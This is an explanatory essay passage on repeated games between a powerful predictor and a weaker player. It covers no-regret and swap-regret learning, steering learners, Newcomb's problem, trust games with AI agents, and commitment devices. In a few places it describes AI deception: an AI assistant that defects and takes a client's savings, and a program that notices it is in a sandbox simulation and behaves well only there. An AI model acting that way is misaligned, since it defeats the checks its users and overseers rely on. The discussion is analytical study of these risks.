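A learner may do worse against a more capable opponent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language-model agent to influence how another learned. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and averaged 1 each. The specially trained agent averaged 3.96 against an ordinary learner, which averaged 0.1. Under the standard payoffs, Press and Dyson's extortioner can never push its opponent below 1. This learner scored far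 less, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting in every round.

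## Can a simple learning rule limit what the predictor takes over many rounds?

The learner that ended up with 0.1 per round had adjusted its play to its results, and its opponent exploited this. Some learning rules prevent such a collapse by limiting the player's *regret*, which is the total she would have earned by playing her best single action in every round, minus the total she actually earned.

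Suppose the weaker player plays the hiding game for 100 rounds. The predictor looks Left 60 times and Right 40 times, and she loses 75 in all. She would have lost 180 by always hiding on the Left and 40 by always hiding on the Right, so her regret is 75 − 40 = 35. This calculation keeps the predictor's moves fixed, although the predictor might have moved differently if she had. Under a *no-regret* rule, regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

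### Multiplicative weights

If the weaker reasoner always plays the action with the best record so far, a predictor can keep the same records and know her next move. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that every rule without randomness has this weakness. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an opponent can always cause a regret of at least half a point per round against such a rule.

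*Multiplicative weights* adds the randomness:

1. She gives every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, she draws an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, she works out what each action would have earned and multiplies its weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power payoff/*h*. Here *h* is the largest possible payoff, and ε sets how fast she learns.

With ε = 1, a weight doubles whenever its action would have earned the full payoff. Suppose she earns 1 for guessing a coin flip correctly and 0 otherwise, and the coin lands heads twice, then tails twice.

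| Round | Weights (heads, tails) | Probability that she guesses heads | Coin | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | Heads | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 4/5 | Tails | 1/5 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2/3 | Tails | 1/3 |

She expects to earn 1.7. Always guessing heads would have earned 2, as would always guessing tails, so her regret is 0.3.

She should learn more slowly in longer games. Hartline shows that with *k* actions, *n* rounds and a learning rate of ε = √(ln *k*/*n*), her expected regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k*/*n*), where *h* is the range of the payoffs. In the hiding game *h* is 3, so the bound is 0.5 for a game of 100 rounds and 0.05 for one of 10,000.

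This is enough to secure the value of the hiding game without any model of the predictor. Suppose the predictor has looked Left in a share *y* of the rounds. The hider would have lost 3*y* per round by always hiding on the Left, and 1 − *y* by always hiding on the Right. Whatever *y* is, the smaller of these losses is at most 0.75. Her average loss can exceed that smaller loss only by her regret per round, so over 10,000 rounds her expected loss is at most 0.80 per round. The same argument works in any two-player game with finitely many actions. By the minimax theorem, for any given mixture of the opponent's actions, some single action earns at least her security level, and a no-regret learner does almost as well as that action.

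She can also do much better than the guarantee. If the predictor always looks Left, the weight on Right grows until she hides there almost every time and loses almost nothing, whereas with the safe mixture she would keep losing 0.75 a round. But the guarantee is weak at first, and after 100 rounds it still allows an average loss of 1.25, which is more than she would lose by always hiding on the Right. She also needs a separate weight for every action, which is impossible if there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them. As with any mixed strategy, she must keep the draw secret.

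If she sees only the payoff of the action she chose, she can try every action occasionally and divide each payoff she sees by the probability with which she chose that action. This makes her estimates correct on average. Hartline's bound for this version comes to about 0.09 per round in the hiding game after 10,000 rounds, instead of 0.05.

A predictor that knows the rule can still make a small profit. In a zero-sum game, its total winnings above the game's value can't exceed her regret, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*. They say the predictor profits while she is still abandoning bad actions, and also when she is slow to respond to a change in its play. Learning faster reduces the first source of profit but increases the second. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) examines how a predictor can collect as much of this profit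 as possible, but the amount per round still shrinks towards zero.

### Steering a learner

In general-sum games the security level may be very low, so a rule that guarantees it may offer little protection. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a predictor can obtain very nearly its Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner by playing its best mixture as leader in every round. The learner's regret would keep growing if she kept playing anything but a best response, so she settles on one. If two responses are equally good for her, the predictor adjusts its mixture slightly to make the one it prefers better for her. The proof assumes that she has no redundant action, meaning one that some mixture of her other actions always matches or beats. D'Andrea (2022) showed in *Playing Against No-Regret Players* that the result can fail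 against several learners, because they may settle on an equilibrium among themselves that is bad for the predictor.

Against many common rules, the predictor can do better still in some games. Multiplicative weights is a *mean-based* rule, which means that it rarely chooses an action whose total record is well behind the best. Deng and colleagues give a game in which this is costly. Here the predictor chooses the row, the weaker player chooses the column, and her payoff comes first. (The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.)

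| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The predictor's Stackelberg value is 0. It gains only when it plays Bottom and she plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, she prefers Middle, and it loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever she does.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the predictor plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the last 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she always plays the action with the best record so far, starting with Left.

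| Rounds | Predictor plays | She plays | Her records at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | She earns | Predictor earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | −50 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 0 | 900 |

The predictor averages 0.9 per round instead of 0. She finishes with 0, and no single action would have earned her more, so her regret is zero. From round 551 onwards, Middle would have earned her 1 every round, but she avoids it because its record still includes the 500 it would have lost her in the first half. Multiplicative weights shifts more gradually between actions, which reduces the predictor's gain at each change, but this makes little difference in a long game. The predictor's average approaches 1 as the 0.1 shrinks.

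She never falls below her security level, which is also 0 in this game. The predictor's extra profit is what it earns beyond what it could have earned by committing openly to one mixture.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in general-sum games, steering a learner to within a certain fixed amount per round of what the best plan would earn is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This should reassure the weaker player only a little, because the result concerns the hardest games, and the plan above needs only one change of action.

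Forgetting old rounds faster doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a rule with low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole game. Against this rule, in a game with three actions each, a predictor that switches whenever the learner becomes certain of an action still averages 1/2, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

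### A seller and a learning buyer

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) had already found that a seller can take nearly everything from a buyer who uses a mean-based rule. In their example, scaled up here to dollars and 1,200 rounds, the seller offers one item per round. It is worth $25 to the buyer half the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time. The buyer knows the item's value before she bids and learns separately what to bid at each value. The best fixed price earns the seller $25 per round, or $30,000 in total.

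The seller instead lets her bid either nothing or $100. A $100 bid always wins the item. It costs her nothing for the first 600 rounds and the full $100 after that.

- When the item is worth $100, she always bids, since she never pays more than it is worth.
- When it is worth $50, bidding builds up a good record at $50 a time and then loses it at the same rate. The record stays above zero until the last round, so she keeps bidding.
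- When it is worth $25, bidding gains her $25 a time and then loses her $75. Its record reaches zero at around round 800, and she stops.

The seller earns $40,000 in total, with $20,000 from rounds 601–800, when she always buys, and $20,000 from the last 400 rounds, when she buys half the time. Braverman and colleagues prove that with a longer list of possible bids, the seller can take almost the whole value of the items, which is $60,000 here.

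The scheme works only if she will bid more than the item is worth. If she never does, the seller can still earn $35,000 by setting a minimum price of $50 for the first 400 rounds and $25 afterwards. Braverman and colleagues cite an earlier study that found most advertisers' bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing were consistent with no-regret learning. Those advertisers may not have used mean-based rules, though, and not every no-regret rule has this weakness.

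### Swap regret

The buyer would have done better with the item worth $50 if she had stopped bidding at round 800, as she did with the item worth $25. Braverman and colleagues designed a rule that also makes this kind of comparison, and proved that a seller facing it cannot do better in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

In ordinary games the corresponding measure is *swap regret*. For each of her actions, she looks only at the rounds in which she played it and asks how much more she would have earned by playing some other action in all of them. Swap regret is the sum of these gains. If *aₜ* is her action in round *t*, *bₜ* is the predictor's, and π is a rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it alone, then

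swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [*u*(π(*aₜ*), *bₜ*) − *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*)].

In the 1,000-round game, she played Right 450 times, and her opponent played Bottom each time. Playing Middle in those rounds would have earned her 450 more, so her swap regret is 450 even though her ordinary regret is zero.

Hartline describes Blum and Mansour's method for keeping swap regret low. The player runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each action. The copy for Right, for example, learns what she should have played in the rounds when she played Right. In each round, every copy recommends probabilities for the actions. She then finds probabilities for her own play that would stay the same if she used them to pick a copy and then followed that copy's recommendation. Each copy learns from the round in proportion to its chance of being picked. With *k* actions, this method takes about *k* times as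 many rounds as ordinary multiplicative weights to reach the same accuracy.

The separate records defeat the predictor's plan. The copy for Right gives little weight to the losses from the first half, because she wasn't playing Right then. As soon as she starts playing Right, its record shows that Middle would earn more, so she moves to Middle, where the predictor loses 2 per round.

Deng and colleagues proved that no predictor can average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. In the rounds when the learner played Right, the predictor used its own actions with certain frequencies. Right must be nearly a best response to those frequencies, because otherwise she could have gained by swapping it for another action. The predictor therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to those frequencies, which can't exceed its Stackelberg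 value. The same is true for each of her other actions, so it is true of the average over all rounds.

A learner with only two actions gets this protection from any no-regret rule. Replacing every Left with Right would mean playing Right throughout, and a no-regret rule keeps the gain from that small. The same is true of replacing every Right with Left. The gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of these two gains, so it must be small too.

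Low swap regret is also necessary for a learning rule to protect her in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if some sequence of payoffs gives a learning rule a swap regret of *R*, then there is a game in which a predictor can earn *R*/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value would give it. That game may be very different from the one she is playing, so a rule with high swap regret may still be safe in hers.

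### What the cap leaves out

The cap can take a long time to have much effect, because mistakes that barely lower her payoff can greatly raise the predictor's. In an example from Hartline, the predictor earns 1 if it plays Up and she plays Left, she earns ε if it plays Up and she plays Right, and all other payoffs are 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, because she always slightly prefers Right. But if ε is 0.01 and her swap regret is 0.005 per round, the predictor can average as much as 0.5.

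The cap also limits only the predictor's payoff, and the learner's may still be low. In the prisoner's dilemma, every round in which she cooperates adds to her regret, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting in nearly every round. This makes her immune to extortion, but the predictor's best reply is to defect as well, and both average 1 instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares learning rules by how well the learner does when she doesn't know what the predictor wants. One rule *Pareto-dominates* another if, in the long run, she does at least as well with it whatever the predictor's goals, and clearly better for some goals. The paper shows that in some games another rule dominates multiplicative weights, but no rule dominates one with low swap regret. All rules with low swap regret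 also leave the predictor the same set of possible long-run outcomes, so it doesn't much matter which of them she uses.

Infinitely many other rules are also undominated, and some may suit her better. In some contract problems, a rule that the other side can manipulate leaves both sides better off. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) shows how to compute the no-regret rule that earns her the most when she has a list of the predictor's possible goals and their probabilities. In effect, she offers a plan of play for each goal and switches to a rule with low swap regret if the predictor departs from all the plans.

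### Private information, budgets and several learners

Many real interactions, such as auctions where bidders have private information or negotiations that take several moves, are more complicated than a repeated table of payoffs. Mansour and colleagues found that keeping swap regret low separately for each piece of private information isn't enough to prevent manipulation in such games. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, introduced a broader measure, *profile swap regret*, and proved that keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation. Calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, but they found an efficient learning rule that keeps it low.

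Simpler repairs may be enough in auctions. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, shows that multiplicative weights becomes safe if a bidder learns at which values to raise her bid, instead of learning a separate bid for each value. If all bidders do this, the seller can't average more than it would earn from the best single auction, even if it changes the format every round. This holds provided that higher bids never reduce the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) gives similar repairs for *first-price auctions*, in which the winner pays their own bid.

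A bidder with a budget may spend early and miss later bargains, or save and miss earlier ones. Fikioris and colleagues explain that no rule can guarantee low regret in this case, but they construct one that never overspends and still limits the predictor to its Stackelberg value, adjusted for the budgets. Their rule also does nearly as well as the best affordable response whenever the predictor keeps to a fixed mixture for a long stretch.

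When several learners face one predictor, it may not be enough for each to protect itself. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers on an online marketplace whose owner has data on all of them. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them jointly. The sellers could prevent this by sharing secret random numbers and acting as one player, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they may share. Collina and colleagues found rules that protect the sellers without shared randomness, as long as every seller follows them. These rules require computing a Nash equilibrium in every round, and they proved that no efficient rules can give this protection in every game unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently.

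## When does being predicted help the weaker player?

When the weaker player was a learner, the predictor was the Stackelberg leader, because it fixed its strategy and waited for her to settle on a best response. Prediction can also make her the leader. If the predictor sees what she will do before it acts, she has in effect moved first, and it can only respond to her move.

### The Commitment Game

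Kovařík and colleagues (2023) give a small example in which only the weaker player gains from prediction. The predictor chooses the row, the weaker player chooses the column, and the predictor's payoff is listed first.

| | She plays Left | She plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Predictor plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither side can predict the other. Left gives her more than Right whatever the predictor does (3 instead of 2 against Up, and 1 instead of 0 against Down), so she plays Left. The predictor can work this out from the table, so it plays Down and gets 2, while she gets 1. She would do better if she played Right and it played Up, but the predictor has no reason to believe a promise to play Right, because she would gain by breaking it.

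Now suppose the predictor foresees her move and plays its best response. If she plays Left, the predictor plays Down and she gets 1. If she plays Right, it plays Up and she gets 2. So she plays Right, and the payoffs are reversed, with 1 for the predictor and 2 for her.

If prediction is free but optional, the old outcome remains an equilibrium alongside the reversed one. The predictor can play Down without predicting, and the weaker player then does best to play Left. But this equilibrium is fragile, because predicting first earns the predictor as much as Down if she plays Left and more if she plays Right. Even a tiny chance of Right is therefore a reason to predict. If someone paid the predictor to do so, only the reversed outcome would remain an equilibrium.

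A small penalty for looking makes little difference. If looking reduces the predictor's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the predictor looks half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the weaker player plays Left 5% of the time. She still averages 2, and the predictor averages 0.95.

She does better still if the predictor sees only her probabilities. She can then play Right just two thirds of the time, which makes Up and Down equally good for the predictor. If it breaks the tie in her favour, she averages 2⅓.

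The predictor can counter by playing Down whatever it foresees. If the weaker player believes it will, she goes back to Left and gets 1. Kovařík and colleagues exclude this by assuming that a predictor always best-responds to what it foresees, and they acknowledge that the assumption limits their results. Her gain in this game depends entirely on that assumption, but in some other games a stubborn predictor does her no harm and may even help her.

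### Checking before trusting

The main example in the same paper is a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without prediction, Alice expects the AI to defect and turns down the offer.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. Although Bobble is a company and Alice is one customer, Bobble is now the weaker player because she can predict its AI and it can't predict her. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first.

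| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts without checking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice checks, and trusts only if it cooperates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

It isn't stable for Alice to always check and the AI to always cooperate. If the AI always cooperates, Alice wastes $7,000 by checking and should trust it instead. If she never checks, Bobble should make the AI defect. In equilibrium, each side therefore has to mix its choices so that the other has no reason to change.

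Let *d* be the probability that the AI defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice earns 25 − 125*d* on average if she doesn't check and 18 − 25*d* if she does. Both equal 16.25 when *d* = 0.07. Bobble always earns 25 from cooperating, while defecting earns 150 if Alice doesn't check and nothing if she does. Cooperating and defecting earn Bobble the same on average if Alice skips the check one time in six. So the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice checks five times in six. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

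Alice checks five times in six at any positive cost below $20,000, because her rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. A cheaper check instead changes how often Bobble defects. If the check costs $3,500, Bobble defects 3.5% of the time, and Alice gains about $20,600.

The old equilibrium also remains possible here. If the AI defects at least 72% of the time, a check isn't worth $7,000, and Alice leaves without checking. The option to check makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee that the two sides will reach it.

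Suppose Alice commits to checking slightly more than five times in six instead of adapting to what Bobble does. Bobble's best choice is then an AI that always cooperates. Alice gains about $19,200 and Bobble still gains $25,000, so her commitment doesn't hurt Bobble.

### Who gains in other games

Kovařík and colleagues prove similar results for a class of games they call *generalised trust games*. In these games, both players would do better if the predicted player could openly commit to an action than they do in any ordinary equilibrium. The only obstacle is that the other player can't trust the predicted player to do what would suit them both. Barring certain ties in the payoffs, if predicting reduces the predictor's payoff by a small enough amount, there is an equilibrium that is better for both players than any available without prediction.

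In zero-sum games, only the predictor can gain, because it can always ignore its forecasts and play its safe strategy.

Prediction can also harm both sides when cooperation depends on a secret. In another of the paper's examples, one person invites another to join a startup that will earn each 100. The invited partner will keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Normally her partner wouldn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to jail. But if he can predict her password, he will steal the money. She foresees this and turns down the project, so each misses out on 100. A stubborn predictor would help her here, since both would be better off if he could bind himself never to predict her password.

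Chicken is less clear-cut. If someone pays the predictor to predict the other driver, the only equilibrium left is the one that favours the predicted driver. Whether she gains depends on which equilibrium the two drivers would otherwise have reached. Kovařík and colleagues also show that, in general, it is computationally hard to tell whether prediction would improve a game for both players.

### When the predictor sees only the odds

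Alice's check revealed exactly what the AI would do. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues ask what happens if a check reveals only the probability of each action, as it would if the AI had a private source of randomness. They use the lending game with Bob's robot, in which cooperation earns each side $20,000, defection costs Alice $100,000, and a check costs $2,000.

Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He will be tempted to submit one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice won't turn it down over a 1% risk. He can keep lowering the rate to 85%, where her average profit just covers the $2,000 she paid for the check. But she can't get that money back, so she will still lend to any robot that gives her a profit from that point on. Bob therefore goes down to five sixths, or about 83%.

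At 83% honesty, lending earns Alice nothing on average, and she has already paid for the check. She foresees this and doesn't check. Bob then has no reason to be honest, so she walks out and both get nothing. Any cost, even a cent, has the same effect. In the earlier game, the predicted player took a risk by being honest less often, because a check would catch the AI exactly when it was going to defect.

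Trust can recover if Alice has a cautious option. Suppose she can show partial trust by moving the business to a safer jurisdiction with higher taxes, where cooperation earns each side $10,000 and defection moves only $25,000 from her to Bob. The robot can't tell which option she has chosen. If it cooperates with probability *p*, full trust earns her 120*p* − 100 and partial trust earns her 35*p* − 25 (in thousands). Full trust is better only if *p* is above 75/85, or about 88%. Bob earns much more when she trusts him fully, so he doesn't lower *p* below about 88%. Alice then makes about $5,900 from full trust, which is enough to pay for a check.

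In the resulting equilibrium, Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time, and the other 8% of the time he submits one that always defects. Alice checks about 31% of the time and otherwise chooses partial trust without checking. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

This wouldn't work if the robot could see how far Alice trusted it. Bob could then make it defect whenever she chose partial trust and cooperate five sixths of the time when she trusted it fully, again leaving her with nothing to gain. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the predicted side sees the other's move before acting, this kind of prediction can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. In the startup example, though, seeing only the odds does no harm, because a randomly generated password stays secret.

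In the original lending game, both players would gain if Alice, the predictor, always checked and lent only to a robot that was certain to cooperate. Bob would submit such a robot, so Alice would gain $18,000 and Bob would gain $20,000. But Alice would have to refuse a robot that was 99% likely to cooperate, even though lending to it would earn her $18,800 on average, and Bob would have to believe that she would refuse it.

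### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about a similar situation, Newcomb's problem, since the 1960s. In it, a closed box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 in the other box. Kovařík and colleagues point out that this can be seen as a variant of the trust game, where the predictor trusts the player by filling the box and the player defects by taking both boxes. Unlike the first player in the trust game, Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and has no interests of its own.

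In Aaronson's version, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the predictor has played hundreds of times without a mistake, but people who take one box would get more on average even if it were much less accurate. If it is right with probability *q*, people who take one box average *q* × $1,000,000, and people who take both average (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxers get more if *q* is above 50.05%.

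The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is either already in the closed box or it isn't, so a friend who could see inside would always tell the player to take both. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory. According to the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one.

What the weaker player does before the prediction matters more than what she does afterward, and the two camps largely agree about what she should do at that stage. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent following causal decision theory should be willing to pay to bind itself in advance, because the commitment can then affect the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent will take both boxes and find one empty if it misses the chance to commit.

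A program that learns by trial and error may not find the profitable disposition either. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that a common type of learning program can't settle on a policy unless every action it takes is the best one given that policy. Such a program can't settle on taking one box, because if the predictor expects that, the closed box is full and taking both would pay $1,000 more.

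The weaker player should not always choose whatever is associated with good news. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an AI agent that trades shares has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. A researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether there will be a scandal. He then writes to ask for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. An agent that receives this letter and pays can be sure there is no scandal, so paying looks like good news. But paying doesn't prevent scandals and only gives the researcher a reason to write, so agents that pay lose about $100.2 million on average, while agents that refuse lose $0.6 million.

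She also gains nothing by acting as if someone had predicted her when nobody has. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran a small version of Newcomb's problem with real money, as part of experiments with 1,305 people. One box always held $1, and the other held $3 or nothing. About 43% of participants who believed that an AI had predicted their choice gave up the certain dollar, compared with 15% to 26% of those who believed that the contents were random. The AI had made no predictions, so everyone who gave up the dollar lost it for nothing. This reduced the total earnings of the group that believed in the prediction by 10.7% if the other box was full and by 42.9% if it was empty.

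Most of these people probably couldn't have justified one-boxing by their own estimates. With these prizes, it pays on average only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time, and participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62%. In a version with five rounds, the AI predicted every time that people would take both boxes, yet 31% still took one box in the last round. A firm could exploit this habit by claiming predictive powers it doesn't have.

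If Newcomb's predictor left the closed box empty for everyone, the weaker player would gain nothing from being disposed to take only that box. The puzzle stipulates that the predictor rewards this disposition, but gives the predictor no reason to do so. A lender or an employer has a reason to reward people it expects to keep their side of a bargain, because it profits from dealing with them.

### Dispositions that others can see

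Parfit (1984) gives a more natural case in *Reasons and Persons*. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver for miles stops. She offers him a reward for driving her home, but she can pay it only after they arrive, when she will have no selfish reason to. If she is purely selfish and can't lie convincingly, he sees that she won't pay, and he drives on.

Suppose the ride is worth $10,000 to her and the reward is $200. If the driver reads people perfectly, a person who would pay gains $9,800, and a person who wouldn't stays in the desert. If he judges people correctly with probability *q* and takes only those he expects to pay, people who would pay gain an average of $9,800*q*, and those who wouldn't gain an average of $10,000(1 − *q*). Being someone who would pay is better if *q* is above 50.5%.

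Parfit generalises this to agreements in which everyone gains if all keep their promises, but each would gain by breaking their own. Other people will exclude anyone they know to be purely selfish from these agreements. A selfish person might therefore do better by becoming trustworthy, but might do better still by seeming trustworthy and cheating in secret. If nobody could deceive anyone, which Parfit imagines might happen with cheap and accurate lie detectors, it would be better for each person to be trustworthy. A good predictor, like a lie detector, removes the advantage of pretending, which helps people who weren't pretending.

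In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how visible a disposition has to be. He compared people who always defect with *constrained maximisers*, who cooperate with anyone they believe is also a constrained maximiser. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets 5. Half the population is of each type, and pairs of constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time.

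| Share of defectors they mistake for cooperators | Constrained maximisers average | Defectors average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 32% | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Honesty therefore pays if others can read people reasonably well, and costs her money if they can't.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can show others how a person is likely to act. Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing a $200 briefcase, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. If the thief expects the owner to weigh only the money and let the matter drop, the thief will steal it. The owner keeps the briefcase if the thief can see that the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway. Frank thought such feelings can work as commitments because their outward signs, such as blushing, are hard to fake.

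Parfit also describes a case based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him visibly insane for a while, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out and can only flee.

These defences fare differently against an opponent that won't yield. If a thief steals from everybody, whatever their temper, the angry owner ends up $300 worse off in court. The robber could have prevented the trick by convincing the man beforehand that he would shoot if anyone touched the bottle. The driver in the desert can more simply demand $9,900. He can see that his passenger would agree and keep her word, so her honesty gets her the ride but doesn't limit the price. She is still better off than if he couldn't read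 her. Measured against the third baseline, however, she does about as badly as the car buyer.

A player that is visibly good-natured can even invite exploitation. In an example from Bell and colleagues, other drivers may take more risks around a self-driving car they know to be careful, which cancels some of the benefit of its caution.

### When the better predictor gets less

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Vladimir Slepnev, in which the weaker player wins nearly all the money. A person and a computer program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program can simulate the person completely, but she knows only that it is a very good predictor.

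That is all she needs to know. Whatever number she writes, the program's best reply is the number that brings the total to 10. So she writes 9, the program predicts this and writes 1, and she gets $9. She shouldn't write 10, because the program would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0. Her security level is zero, and an equal split would have given her $5.

She doesn't need a perfect predictor here either. Suppose the program predicts the 9 with probability *q* and otherwise writes 5. She then averages 9*q* dollars, which is more than $5 if *q* is above 56%.

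The game is related to a puzzle called *Agent Simulates Predictor*. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the player has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, and the predictor has only a general understanding of how the player reasons. The player works out whether the closed box is full, treats its contents as fixed, and takes both boxes. The predictor can tell that anyone who reasons this way will take both, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the player does worse than it would have without the simulation.

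In both games, the side that runs the simulation treats the other's action as a fact and adapts to it. In the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, readers compare Slepnev's game to Chicken, where a rock on the accelerator would defeat any intelligent driver. One notes that the program could respond by rewriting itself to always write 9. Another points out that if a predictor cares enough about punishing greed, it is playing for different payoffs and might let both sides get nothing.

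Soares and Fallenstein discuss a more systematic remedy called *policy selection*, which they trace partly to Gauthier. The agent chooses a rule for every situation it might face, before taking account of the one it is in. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* applies this to Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent picks its rule early, while it knows too little to tell what the predictor will do and can still see its choice as connected with the prediction. The post calls this a "dirty trick" that offers no real insight.

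Suppose the program in Slepnev's game adopts the rule of always writing 5. If the person knows this, she should write 5 too. But she can't simulate the program, and if she hasn't heard of the rule she will write 9, and both will get nothing. Her ignorance is a kind of protection, because the rule can't influence her unless she knows about it. Whether the rule is worth adopting depends on how many people learn of it. The program gets $1 from each person if it always yields to a 9. Under the rule it gets $5 from those who write 5 and nothing from those who write 9, so it earns more if more than one person in five writes 5. The program should therefore probably yield if it plays once against a stranger, and adopt the rule if it plays against thousands of people who talk to each other.

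### The conditions for a gain

Being predicted can help the weaker player only if there is some outcome that benefits both sides. The hiding game has no such outcome, so the predictor never has a reason to make a concession.

The weaker player's disposition must also be stable, and the predictor must be able to read it. Kovařík and colleagues mention several ways this can fail when the player is a computer program. Its owner might hand over false source code or change the code after the predictor checks it, and a capable program might notice that it is in a simulation and behave well only there. A predictor that suspects any of this has no reason to trust the code it reads or the behavior it simulates.

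Finally, the predictor has to choose the response that is best for itself, given what it predicts. A stubborn predictor, which doesn't do this, may do no harm in a trust game, because it only wants the weaker player to be honest. But when the two sides are dividing a fixed sum, a stubborn predictor can take back everything the weaker player gained by being predictable.

The used car meets the first condition, since any price between $6,000 and $10,000 benefits both sides. Suppose the buyer would truly refuse to pay more than $7,000. A seller without software asks $9,000 and loses the sale. A seller whose software predicts her refusal, and who sets the most profitable price given it, sells her the car for $7,000, so prediction leaves her $3,000 better off. But the software estimates what she would actually pay, so if she is bluffing, the seller will still ask $9,900. A seller with many customers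 may also let a buyer leave even when she isn't bluffing, so that other buyers don't learn to refuse.

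## When do commitments and bright-line rules protect the weaker player?

A seller who can predict the car buyer will offer her a better price only if she really would refuse to pay more than $7,000, so she needs a way to commit herself to refusing. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described how people make such commitments and argued that bargainers can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of their freedom to choose.

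### Binding yourself

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. She can say she won't go any higher, but the seller has no reason to believe her. Suppose she instead makes an enforceable bet with a third person that she will lose $5,000 on if she pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost her $22,000 in all, so she would refuse. The seller can only take the $16,000 or keep the house.

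The car buyer can copy this. Her limit is $10,000, and she promises to give a friend $3,500 if she pays more than $7,000 for the car. Any price above $7,000 would now leave her worse off than not buying, so her limit falls to $7,000. If the seller's software estimates the new limit correctly and the seller could get $6,000 elsewhere, the seller does best to accept $7,000. The buyer then gains $3,000 instead of $100.

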